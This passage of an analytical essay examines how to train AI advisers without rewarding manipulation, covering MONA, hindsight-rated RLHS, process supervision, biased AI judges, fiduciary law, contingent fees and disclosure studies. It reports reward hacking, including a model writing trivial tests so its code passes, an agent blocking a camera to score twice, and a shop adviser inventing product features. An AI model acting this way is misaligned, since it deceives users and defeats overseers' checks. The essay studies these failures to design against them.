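A third option is to score the adviser on what the patient understands. After the consultation, the clinic could ask a type A patient how likely surgery is to work and deduct the squared error from the adviser's score. The adviser loses nothing if she gives the correct answer of 80%, 0.04 if she believed the promise and answers 100%, and 0.09 if she took in nothing and guesses 50%. A clear, honest explanation scores highest, and persuading her to have the operation adds nothing. This seems to me the most promising of the three options, but a promise she believes still scores higher than honest advice she doesn't understand, so the clinic would need to check the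 adviser's facts separately.

### One step at a time

*MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, leaves later rewards out of the sum that training maximizes. For an action *a* in situation *s*, that sum is

*r_I*(*s*, *a*) + *r_A*(*s*, *a*),

where *r_I* is the immediate reward and *r_A* is the overseer's approval, which the overseer gives without seeing what happens next. Any longer plan therefore has to come from the overseer's judgment.

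In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA and the same rewards led to a lower measured reward but better code. The model tried easy tests during MONA training too, but the test-writing step received no reward for making the next step easier.

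In another experiment, an agent pushes a box into a hole on a small grid. The task ends when a camera detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* rechecked published results in which a network with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of runs and one trained with MONA never cheated.

If each consultation at the clinic is one step, the adviser no longer gains from building a patient's trust to use later, or from slowly changing what she wants. However, an overseer who thinks rapport is valuable will approve of flattery that looks like rapport. And if the clinic counts the patient's eventual recovery as part of the same step, the adviser is rewarded for a false promise as much as it was before.

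### Showing raters the consequences

When people rate advice right after hearing it, they have to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with hindsight simulation, which shows raters a simulated result before they judge the advice. A simulated user talks to the adviser and makes a choice, and a language model then generates the outcome.

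Their main setting was a shop. The adviser could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them, for example to find a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the customer, and buying an unsuitable product was worth −1. The value of buying a suitable product was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. When the researchers trained a small model on immediate ratings, simulated customers rated it 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true value of their choices averaged −0.71. The model had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Training on hindsight ratings lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the true value to 0.18. The true value was still 0.12 when the adviser's own model simulated the consequences.

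Two hundred people then tried advisers trained in each way:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is good evidence, because real people made the choices and the first row shows that they couldn't tell the two advisers apart at the time. But they picked their questions from a short menu and read answers prepared in advance. Luck also played no part in the results, which depended on fixed facts such as whether a television had 8K resolution.

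Rating advice in hindsight removes the reward for raising false hopes, but not the reward for getting users to comply, because the result still depends on what the user chose after hearing the advice. In the clinic, simulated patients who hear the false promise would choose the right treatment and recover more often. About 24 in every 100 would also find that the promise was false, and they might rate the adviser lower than they would have if it had warned them. If a recovery is worth 1, the false promise no longer earns a higher average rating once each of these patients deducts an extra 0.16 or more (0.0375 divided by 0.2375). Hindsight ratings could therefore discourage the promise if raters resent a broken promise more than bad luck.

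Outcome bias also returns in medicine. A rater who sees one simulated patient's operation fail will tend to mark down advice that was right. A simulator can avoid this by running the same decision a hundred times, which is impossible in reality, and showing the rater that, say, 80 patients recovered. That recovery rate is in effect the ex ante score, and it is only as accurate as the simulator.

*MONA* objects that using hindsight rewards plans that unfold over several steps, and recommends relying on the overseer's foresight and fixing single-step faults in other ways. The objection is stronger for an adviser that sees a patient for years than for one that sells a customer a television. It also concerns future systems more than present ones. *MONA* doesn't recommend its method for today's models, whereas Liang and colleagues' adviser misled simulated customers after a modest amount of ordinary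 training.

Some newer systems get hindsight from the real user's replies. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a grader reads the user's next reply and, if it contains information that would have improved the previous answer, writes a short hint for training. This catches many honest mistakes. But a patient who has believed a false promise will reply with thanks, so the grader will find nothing to correct.

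### Grading the reasoning

A grader can also score each step of the adviser's reasoning, which is called process supervision. At the clinic, the steps might be reading the scan, asking what the patient wants, stating the odds and making a recommendation. The false promise would fail at the third step however many patients recovered. Grading each step therefore removes the reward for any kind of influence that the grader recognizes and marks down.

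Rewarding the quality of the decision doesn't remove the reward for using one step to prepare another. The models that learned to cheat in *MONA*'s experiments received a grade for every step, and they cheated because ordinary training added the grades together. An adviser could do something similar by asking a patient, "You'd like to be active again, wouldn't you?" She says yes, and the adviser records that she wants to be active, then gets a high grade for respecting her wishes when it recommends surgery. Optimizing each step separately would remove the reward for asking the leading question, unless the question itself earned a high grade.

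The grades also have to be based on the reasoning. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known faults of AI judges, meaning that a judge may miss errors in the steps and check only whether the final result is correct. Some methods use the result deliberately. *RELACE* (2026) assigns credit to an action by comparing the probability a model gives it with and without information about how the task ended. This is a sensible way to find the steps that mattered in a long task, but for an adviser it would give credit to whichever sentence persuaded the patient.

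### When the grader knows less than the adviser

Suppose the adviser always reads the scan correctly and the grader does so 80% of the time. If the grader's mistakes are random, they only slow training down, because the right recommendation still earns the most on average. If they are systematic, the adviser can learn to predict them and recommend whatever the grader will think is right. With every patient following its advice, the success rate would then be

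0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.69,

instead of 0.75. An outcome reward would have found the better policy. This is Silver and Sutton's objection to human prejudgement, and *MONA* accepts it as a cost. Its example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who shared the experts' view would have trained the program not to play it.

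The adviser could explain its reading of the scan to the grader. This would correct some of these mistakes, but it would also give the adviser a chance to persuade the grader. *MONA* acknowledges that letting a system argue for its actions can make faults within a single step more likely.

AI judges are easy to sway. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that they preferred answers labeled as an expert's to similar answers labeled as an ordinary person's or a language model's, and hardly ever mentioned the label when explaining their verdicts. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) cites earlier work in which persuasive cues, such as a claim that most people agree, raised judges' scores for wrong solutions to math problems. These judges mostly had only text to go on, but access to the facts doesn't fully solve the problem. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge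 that could inspect a database confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved correctly, but still failed the work after reading a false note from a supposed expert, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99.

Such weaknesses do more harm in training, because a model rewarded by a biased judge may learn to exploit the bias instead of improving its answers, according to *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026). Better judges reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of those from a stronger family of models. Adding judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. Going from one vote to five raised the weakest judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

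The clinic can limit the problem by showing the grader only the scan, the recommended treatment and the odds that the adviser stated. A warm tone then can't affect the score, and a program can compare "certain to work" with 80% by arithmetic. It still takes judgment to decide whether an explanation was clear or a leading question was unfair, and an adviser could learn to game those parts of the score.

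### Using outcomes to train the grader

A grader also needs outcomes to estimate the odds it uses. If a new technique raised the success rate of surgery for type B patients from 40% to 80%, a grader with old records would keep marking surgery as a mistake. Baron and Hershey accept that results are fair evidence about a decision when the decision maker knows more than the judge, and especially when the decision maker may want to deceive the judge. Both could be true of a capable AI adviser.

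The natural compromise is to use outcomes to train and audit the grader, but never to reward individual pieces of advice. *MONA* ranks the sources of an overseer's approval roughly from safest to least safe, which helps show where this compromise can go wrong.

| Source of the approval | What it would mean at the clinic |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help her finish the task in her own way | A doctor asks whether the message fits the plan she would follow |
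| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on | A doctor judges the message without seeing what follows |
| A more powerful predictor does this for her | A research team or a prediction market estimates the benefit |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | A doctor takes over after the first message, and the clinic scores the result |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | The adviser treats a simulated patient to the end |
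| The AI finishes the task in reality | The clinic counts recoveries |

The last row is an ordinary outcome reward, but the incentive to manipulate can return as early as the third row, before anyone has observed a result. A good prediction market on how likely a patient is to recover after a given message will put a higher price on the false promise, because more patients who hear it recover. *MONA* warns of a similar problem in its loan experiment, where traders might notice that a summary secretly encodes an applicant's nationality and predict a high reward. The grader's estimate includes the effect of persuasion if the question is "Will she recover after hearing this?" but not if it is "How good is this treatment for a knee like hers?"

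The same distinction applies to the grader's training data. Among type A patients whom the adviser tells to have surgery, 75.5% recover after honest advice and 79.25% after the false promise. A grader that learns from messages and recoveries will therefore reward the promise. If it learns only from the type of knee, the treatment the patient actually had and the result, it will estimate that surgery works 80% of the time whatever the adviser said. Estimating these odds is easy in the example because patients who ignore the advice choose at random. In a real clinic, healthier patients may prefer one treatment, so the odds should come from randomized trials where possible.

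Advice can also distort the records. Suppose the adviser talks a third of disappointed surgery patients into reporting success. The recorded success rate of surgery for type B patients rises from 40% to 60%, which is still below the 70% for physiotherapy, so the grader continues to favor the right treatment. If the adviser persuaded more than half of them, surgery would have the higher recorded rate. Having an independent surgeon examine patients would prevent this, and the clinic would need far fewer examinations to estimate four success rates than to reward every consultation.

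There is little direct evidence on how well learned graders work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced the perfect overseer with two trained models, one predicting intended behavior and the other predicting cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Training ran for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may have learned too little to either cheat or do the task.

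*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues for the opposite policy in a recommender system. Its developers consider a learned reward model easier to game than real user feedback. In live tests, watch time rose by 0.54% with the reward model, 0.61% with user feedback and 0.12% with a mixture of the two. But a recommender can raise watch time by changing what people like, so we can't tell from these figures which method steered users less. The mixture also rewarded individual recommendations based on user feedback, which the proposed hybrid would rule out.

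A clinic that keeps messages out of the grader's data can still bring the incentive back if it chooses among graders by how many patients recover. The incentive is weaker than under an outcome reward, because a choice among ten graders carries about as much information as three or four yes-or-no answers, while rewarding 100,000 consultations individually supplies up to 100,000 such answers. The difference shrinks if the clinic repeats the choice every week.

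The clinic can test the grader with pairs of messages that recommend the same treatment for the same knee, one giving the real odds and the other making a promise. If the second message scores higher, the grader has brought back the incentive to make promises, and the clinic can correct the grader before training an adviser on its scores.

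## The duty of loyalty when the adviser gains from the outcome

Correcting the grader only helps if whoever controls the adviser wants it corrected. A company that earns more when patients have surgery has a reason not to correct a grader that is biased toward surgery. Lawmakers have long faced this problem with human advisers and have addressed it largely through fiduciary law. A fiduciary is a person entrusted with someone else's interests, such as a trustee, a lawyer or, under US federal law, an investment adviser.

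### Care and loyalty

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment advisers, divides their fiduciary duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). Under the duty of care, an adviser must give advice that is in the client's best interest, judged by the client's own objectives, so it has to ask what those are. Under the duty of loyalty, it must not place its own interests ahead of the client's, and it must eliminate or disclose every conflict of interest that might incline it, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that isn't disinterested.

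An adviser on knee surgery fails in its duty of care if it never asks whether the patient would rather live with a stiff knee. Asking does not satisfy its duty of loyalty if it still recommends surgery because it gains more from surgery.

An adviser can break these rules without meaning to, because one of the antifraud provisions behind them requires only negligence, although another requires a guilty state of mind. The duty covers everything the adviser tells an existing client, including which type of account to open, and it applies to automated "robo-advisers" too. A client can't waive the duty entirely. If the adviser discloses a conflict and the client consents, that can keep the conflict from being a breach in itself, but the advice must still be in the client's best interest. If a conflict is too complicated to explain, the adviser should remove it or reduce it until they can explain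 it.

The duty is also limited by the service the adviser agreed to provide. The SEC left open how far the law applies to impersonal advice, which doesn't claim to meet a particular person's needs. A chatbot that explains index funds to anyone who asks seems to give impersonal advice, but less so once it remembers the user's salary, debts and retirement plans.

### A share of the gains

Since 1940, Congress has generally barred investment advisers from charging fees that rise with a client's profits, even though such fees seem to align the adviser's interests with the client's. A Senate report called the arrangement "heads I win, tails you lose". According to the SEC's 1997 proposal, *Exemption To Allow Investment Advisers To Charge Fees Based Upon a Share*, Congress feared that advisers would take undue risks with clients' money.

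Suppose an adviser takes 20% of any gain on a client's $100,000 and bears none of the losses. A safe fund will gain 5%. A risky fund is equally likely to gain 30% or lose 30%.

| | Client's average gain before the fee | Adviser's average fee |
|---|---|---|
| Safe fund | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky fund | $0 | $3,000 |

The adviser earns three times as much by recommending the worse fund. In 1970 Congress allowed a different formula for large contracts, the fulcrum fee, which rises when the investments beat a market index and falls when they trail it. Suppose the fee is $3,000, plus or minus 4% of the amount by which the account beats or trails an index that gains 5%. The safe fund then pays the adviser $3,000 and the risky one $2,800 on average. But a fund equally likely to gain 35% or lose 25% would also pay $3,000 on average. The symmetrical fee stops rewarding risk, but it gives the adviser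 no financial reason to steer a nervous client away from this fund and toward the safe one, because it doesn't depend on how much risk the client can bear.

An adviser paid 20% of each year's gains can collect fees from a client who makes nothing overall. If the account gains $30,000 one year and loses $30,000 the next, the adviser still collects $6,000. The SEC's earlier rules required advisers to subtract losses from gains over at least a year, and to tell clients about the measurement period and the incentive to take risks. In 1997 the SEC proposed dropping these conditions for wealthy clients, arguing that people who understand the risks of such fees and can protect themselves should negotiate their own terms.

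The exemption for wealthy clients still exists. Since June 29, 2026, an adviser may charge a performance fee to a client with at least $1.4 million under its management or a net worth above $2.7 million, according to an SEC order in the Federal Register (2026). Wealth is a crude test of who can see through an adviser's incentives, and it would be little use in a clinic, because being rich doesn't help a patient read a scan. The ban also doesn't cover fees based on other measures, such as net income, according to a staff report held by the SEC Historical Society (1992).

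An AI adviser that is rewarded 1 for a recovery and 0 for anything else has the same kind of one-sided incentive. If one operation cures 80% of patients but seriously injures 10%, and another treatment cures 78% and injures nobody, the adviser gets a higher average reward by recommending the operation.

### Fees that depend on a verdict

Lawyers have more freedom to share in the result. The model rule on fees in the American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship* allows contingent fees, which depend on the outcome of the case, if the client signs a written agreement that explains how the fee works. These fees allow people who couldn't otherwise afford a lawyer to sue. Under an older professional code, reproduced in the University of Houston Law Center's *Financial Ability to Employ Counsel*, lawyers were generally supposed to decline a contingent fee from a client who could pay a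 reasonable fixed one.

Even in an ordinary injury claim, giving the lawyer a share of the recovery doesn't fully align the lawyer's interests with the client's. Suppose the defendant offers $90,000 now, while 200 more hours of work would bring in $120,000 on average. If the lawyer's share is one-third, turning down the offer gains the client an average of $20,000 and the lawyer $10,000. That is $50 an hour for the lawyer, who may earn more by recommending the settlement and taking another case.

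The model rule forbids contingent fees in criminal defense, and forbids fees that depend on securing a divorce or on the amount of alimony, support or property settlement. Suppose a man accused of murder will pay his lawyer $50,000 if the jury acquits him of everything and nothing otherwise. A murder conviction means 20 years in prison and manslaughter means 8. The probabilities here are invented:

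| What the lawyer advises | Chance of acquittal | Average sentence | Lawyer's average fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plead guilty to manslaughter | 0% | 8 years | $0 |
| Go to trial and let the jury consider manslaughter | 20% | 10 years | $10,000 |
| Go to trial on murder alone | 30% | 14 years | $15,000 |

The lawyer's ranking is the reverse of the one that minimizes prison time. A defendant might reasonably risk a longer sentence for a chance of going free, but he needs advice from someone who isn't paid to prefer that risk. *Ethics Opinion 714*, from the New York County Lawyers' Association, lists the lawyer's temptation to avoid a plea bargain as one reason for the ban. A New York State court decision adds that a lawyer paid only for complete acquittal has a stake in whether the jury may consider lesser charges.

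In *People v. Winkler* (1988), a convicted man argued that his lawyer's contingent fee explained why the lawyer never asked the jury to consider manslaughter, didn't pursue an intoxication defense and advised him poorly about testifying. The New York Court of Appeals called such a fee "unquestionably unethical" but refused to overturn convictions automatically because of one, requiring the defendant to show that the conflict affected his representation. With a trained model, as with a lawyer, it is easier to ban an incentive than to prove afterward that it changed a particular piece of advice.

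Critics of contingent fees in divorce cases say they give the lawyer a personal interest in preventing reconciliation, since the lawyer earns nothing if the couple make up. The court in *Jordan v. Westerman*, a leading case discussed in *Contingent Fees in Domestic Relations Actions*, cited society's interest in reconciliation. Not all jurisdictions treat this as grounds for a ban. The D.C. Bar's version of the rule says that contingent fees are rarely justified in family cases but permits them.

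### Payments from someone else

Australia's Corporations Act is stricter about payments from third parties. Advisers who give personal financial advice to retail clients must act in the client's best interests and put those interests first in a conflict. The Act also bans "conflicted remuneration", meaning benefits that could reasonably be expected to influence the advice, with exceptions that include some insurance commissions. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the payment changed a recommendation. The ban generally doesn't cover payments from the client, so the Act targets divided loyalty more than payment by results.

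The Act also applies these duties to any person or company that offers advice through a computer program. This prevents a firm from arguing that nobody gave the advice, but the Act does not specify what the firm has to change inside the program.

### The company's stake and the model's objective

A human adviser who is paid by results has a financial incentive and also gives the advice. With an AI adviser, these roles can be separate, because the company has the financial stake while the model gives the advice and has an objective from its training.

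Suppose a charity offers the AI knee adviser for free and trains it on patients' reports of recovery. The charity earns nothing from surgery, but the training still rewards the model for making false promises and for getting patients to change their reports. Now suppose a company charges the clinic $100 per reported recovery but trains its model only on the results of clinical trials. This training doesn't reward the model for persuading anyone, but the incentive would return if the company chose between versions of the model by how much money they earned.

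A duty of loyalty applies fairly easily to the company. A court can identify the company's interests, and it can prohibit the $100 fee or order the company to keep revenue figures out of training decisions. The charity is a harder case because it has no interest that conflicts with the patient's. The words "consciously or unconsciously" cover advisers who don't notice their own bias, but they still refer to conflicts of interest, and a reward signal isn't obviously an interest in the legal sense. The duty of care fits the charity better, because the charity released an adviser that ignores patients' objectives and the charity could have found this out by testing.

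The SEC came close to regulating the objective directly. In July 2023 it proposed a rule on predictive data analytics, covering technology that brokers and investment advisers use to predict, guide or optimize for investors' behavior. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, and disclosure would not have been enough. Firms objected that the definition would cover ordinary software. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, leaving automated advisers under the general duties in its 2019 interpretation. The proposed requirement applied only when the technology favored the firm's interests, so it probably would not have covered a model that steered investors without benefiting the firm.

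### Information fiduciaries and loyal AI

Most chatbots are neither lawyers nor registered investment advisers, so these duties don't apply to them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that some online companies should owe their users fiduciary duties because, like doctors and lawyers, they invite people's trust and know far more about their users than their users know about them. These duties would be narrower than those a doctor owes a patient. A company could still make money from personal data, but couldn't use it to betray or manipulate its users.

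In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company with a duty of loyalty to its users would have divided loyalties, because its directors already owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders. If the company earns its money by holding users' attention and selling targeted advertisements, serving users loyally would mean giving up much of that income. A duty strong enough to require this would transform the business, and a weaker one would change little while making tougher regulation seem unnecessary.

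Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that corporate law doesn't entitle directors to break other laws for profit, so a legal duty to users would limit what they may do for stockholders. He seems right about the law, since some investment advisers are already part of publicly traded companies and still owe duties to their clients. But his reply doesn't resolve Khan and Pozen's practical worry. A company that profits from steering users will look for ways to do it that a court can't detect, and a reward used in training is much harder to inspect than a commission in a contract.

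In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey and colleagues apply the idea to the design of AI systems. They consider a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimize conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones transparent and have it prioritize users' interests. This standard could apply to the charity's model as well as the company's fee. They hope loyalty will give products a competitive advantage, and they also consider regulation. Competition will help less where patients can't tell a loyal adviser from a persuasive one.

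Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman's *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is for organizations that already have fiduciary duties and want to automate some of their work. The designer should study the setting, identify the people the system serves, assess their best interests, and only then build and audit the system for loyalty and care. Identifying whom the system serves matters at the clinic because the clinic pays for the adviser but the patient acts on its advice. Assessing the patient's best interests is hard if the adviser can change what the patient wants.

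### Prices per result and advertisements

Some companies already charge for AI by the result. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, introduced its chatbot Fin in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved conversation. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Suppose that of 100 customers, Fin helps 50, 10 give up in frustration, and 40 ask for a human. Intercom would charge $59.40, including $9.90 for the customers who gave up. Intercom therefore has a financial stake in how conversations end. The pricing doesn't show that Intercom trains Fin on the number of resolved conversations, and the businesses paying the bill have a reason to check that number.

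Advertising gives the developer a stake in what users buy. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the answers say. The following month Anthropic announced that Claude would remain free of advertising. Separating advertisements from answers addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, an answer that favors a sponsor. It would do less to prevent a subtler one, in which a company chooses between models partly by advertising revenue and so ends up with the one that keeps people talking about things they could buy.

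*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, lists influence by advertisers, platforms and developers separately from attacks by hackers. These parties can shape an AI agent through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives, all of which may be legal.

A 2025 Utah law lets a mental health chatbot advertise a product in conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The company also can't use what people tell the chatbot to target advertisements at them, except advertisements for the chatbot itself. These are in effect rules about loyalty. They restrict what the company does with users' confidences, but not the results on which it trains the chatbot.

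### The user's health and the insurer's

Jenkins and colleagues give an example in which the wording of advice doesn't show whose interests it serves. One AI agent tells someone to stand up because her vital signs suggest a health risk. Another agent gives the same advice mainly because an insurer requires its customers to behave in certain ways. They consider the first supportive and say the second may be exploitative manipulation. They add that current frameworks can't reliably be used to tell such cases apart.

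The second verdict needs some care, because standing up may do her just as much good whoever wants her to do it, and the insurer gains if she stays healthy. Their interests are partly aligned, like those of a client and an adviser who takes a share of the profits. But the insurer may be paying for prompts she obeys rather than for her health, which is what she wants. Under the SEC's standard for investment advisers, that payment would be a conflict of interest from the start, even if every prompt so far had been good for her, because it might incline the agent toward advice that isn't disinterested.

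Suppose an AI agent has 100 occasions to prompt a user to stand up. Standing would help her on 90 of them, but on the other ten she has a sprained ankle or badly needs to rest. An agent that serves her prompts her only on the 90, while one rewarded for her compliance prompts her on all 100. An auditor who reads only the 90 prompts that both agents give will find no difference between them. A developer could find the difference by testing the agent on simulated users who ought to stay seated.

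## Consent to advice from an adviser with a stake

The user whose AI agent tells her to stand up might not mind the insurer's payment if she knew about it. She might even choose the stricter agent because she ignores gentle reminders. Medicine has the most developed rules about this kind of consent, since a surgeon who operates without it wrongs the patient even if she recovers.

### Consent in medicine

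In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished a signature that satisfies a hospital's rules from a patient's genuine authorization, which requires the patient to act intentionally, with substantial understanding and free of other people's control. Doctors therefore have to disclose the relevant facts, help her understand them and leave her free to refuse. A knee patient who hears the false promise never gets the facts. Another might hear "four in five" but misunderstand it as a guarantee. If a patient agrees to surgery for fear of disappointing the adviser, it is doubtful that her choice is voluntary.

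In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California held that the facts relevant to a patient's consent can include the doctor's own interests. John Moore had leukemia, and his doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. By Moore's account, which the court had to assume was true at that stage, Golde arranged before the operation to take parts of the spleen for research and didn't tell him. For almost seven years afterward, Moore traveled from Seattle to Los Angeles to give samples of blood, bone marrow and sperm because he believed his health required it. The university patented a cell line grown from his cells, and Golde acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a company that paid for access to it.

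The court held that a doctor seeking consent must tell the patient about any research or financial interest he has that is "unrelated to the patient's health" but could sway his judgment. This duty applied even if removing the spleen was good treatment, because a reasonable patient would want to know that such an interest might have influenced the recommendation, even unconsciously. Golde argued that research on cells already removed couldn't harm the patient. The court accepted this only for a doctor who had no research plans when he recommended the operation.

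The ruling would cover a doctor who earned a commission on knee surgery. It fits the clinic's AI adviser less well, because a reward for recovery isn't "unrelated to the patient's health". But the court's reasoning applies more broadly than its rule. A patient who would rather live with a stiff knee would want to know that the adviser scores lower when she refuses surgery.

Timing also matters differently for a trained model. Golde's plans could influence his recommendation only if he already had them when he made it, but the model's incentives come from training on earlier patients. A clinic could truthfully tell a patient "we don't train on your conversations" and leave out the training that shaped the advice.

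### What an AI adviser would have to disclose

"Our adviser wants you to get better" would be a poor disclosure, because it names the goal and hides the measurement. A patient could do more with the following:

| Subject | What the clinic could tell the patient | What she could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Training favored advice after which more patients reported success | Ask about the option that earns the adviser less |
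| Period | The clinic asked patients once, after six months | Ask someone else about the next ten years |
| Measure | Patients judged their own knees, sometimes after talking to the adviser | Have a surgeon examine the knee |
| Methods | The adviser uses praise, and it sounds more certain than its record justifies | Ask for the success rates alone |

The adviser's methods of persuasion are the hardest part to disclose, because nobody chose them and the developer may not know what they are. The developer would have to test for them, for instance by comparing how many patients follow the same recommendation in different wordings. The clinic could then report, for example, that 95 in 100 patients follow the adviser when it promises success and 70 in 100 when it gives the odds.

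A patient also needs numbers to correct for the adviser's overconfidence. If the adviser promises success to everyone and its recommended treatments work 75% of the time, she should read "certain" as 75% until she learns the odds for her type of knee. She can't work out how far to adjust from a warning that the adviser "may sometimes be overconfident".

### Agreeing to a goal, a method or an act

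Suppose a man asks an AI coach to get him exercising three times a week. He has agreed to the goal, but not to every way of reaching it. He may welcome blunt reminders but object to invented warnings about his heart. Similarly, nearly all the clinic's patients share the adviser's goal of recovery, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to false promises.

If a person agrees to a coach's method, such as two reminders on any day he tries to skip, the coach doesn't need his permission for each reminder. Asking every time would defeat the purpose. The agreement becomes riskier as the method becomes harder for him to observe. He can count reminders, but if he tells the coach it may "use whatever motivates me", he can't tell what he has accepted.

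A runner could even agree to some deception, such as by asking his coach to say that the finish is closer than it is. This seems harmless, because he chose the trick and little depends on any one lie. A knee patient can't authorize false promises about surgery in the same way, because she must later give a more important consent, to the operation itself, and for that she needs the real odds.

### Commitments made in advance

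On Sunday the man asks the coach to push him, but on Wednesday evening he tells it to leave him alone. He may have made the first request because he expected the second, like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until they had passed the Sirens. But on Wednesday he may know something he didn't know on Sunday, such as that his ankle hurts.

Suppose the coach's client tries to skip 20 workouts in three months, 15 from laziness and five for good reasons. By his own standards, being pushed to work out is worth 1 when he is lazy and −4 when he has a good reason to skip, such as a sore ankle. If the coach overrides all 20 refusals, he ends up with 15 − 20 = −5. If it first asks why he wants to skip, learns of four of the five good reasons and lets him skip those workouts, he ends up with 15 − 4 = 11. But a coach rewarded for completed workouts is credited with 20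 if it overrides everything and only 16 if it asks, so it shouldn't decide which refusals count.

He can settle this in advance by specifying which refusals the coach may challenge, how often and until what date. Pain, illness or any other new fact should suspend the agreement at once. A request to end it could take effect after a day, to give a passing mood time to fade, as long as the coach can't use that day to argue with him. He should also have an off switch that the coach doesn't control.

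How binding a commitment should be depends on how much harm it would do to enforce it wrongly. A day's delay in canceling reminders is acceptable because an unwanted reminder is only a nuisance. But an unwanted operation is a serious injury, so a patient must be able to withdraw her consent right up to the anesthetic, whatever she told the adviser a month earlier.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

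Virtually all policies on conflicts of interest use disclosure, according to *The Limits of Transparency* by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), found that disclosure can increase the bias in advice, and that clients generally don't discount biased advice enough even when they know about the conflict.

Cain's dissertation describes an experiment with 147 students. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Clients saw each jar from a distance for about ten seconds, read one adviser's suggestion and estimated the jar's value. They earned more for more accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when clients were accurate. The others earned more when clients guessed too high, and about half of these advisers' clients read a prominent note saying so. The jars contained $18.16 on average.

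| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Client's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00, but the gap between suggestion and estimate grew by only about $2.50, which was not statistically significant. Clients whose advisers disclosed a conflict made the largest errors. Their average estimate was almost exactly right only because people tended to underestimate the jars' value and the inflated advice raised their estimates.

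Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have felt less guilty once the client had been warned, which he calls moral licensing, or they may have inflated their suggestions to offset the discount they expected clients to apply. Guilt may have no counterpart in a trained model, but the second reason doesn't require feelings. If patients who read a disclosure follow fewer recommendations, an outcome reward favors whatever gets them to follow more.

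Cain and Moore also tested whether people can resist a method of influence after learning about it. They asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, first suggesting an answer 50% too high or 50% too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer, and told others that it was random or that its source "may have been trying" to influence them. High suggestions still led to higher answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. A patient who knows that the adviser likes to mention its best results first may be no better protected.

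Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can reduce advisers' bias as well as increase it. Which happens depends on whether advisers see the setting as one where clients come first or where people look after themselves. The reduction may not carry over to an AI adviser, which has no professional norms to be reminded of unless training has given it some.

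### Pressure to say yes

The Supreme Court of California worried that disclosing a doctor's interests might distract patients from their health, but decided that patients were entitled to the information anyway. It did not consider that the disclosure might make the advice harder to refuse.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, tested this with strangers in Pittsburgh and Durham. A chooser picked one of two lotteries after hearing an adviser's recommendation. Nearly everyone in a separate group preferred lottery A, but the adviser won something only if the chooser took B. Choosers could see all the prizes, so they didn't depend on the adviser for facts. In some pairs the adviser had to disclose the conflict in writing. The table gives the share of choosers who took B, the worse lottery.

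| How the chooser decided | No disclosure | Adviser disclosed the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the adviser | 42% | 76% |
| In front of the adviser, with larger prizes | 30% | 75% |
| In private | 12% | 42% |
| In front of the adviser, then again in private | 21% both times | 71%, then 41% |

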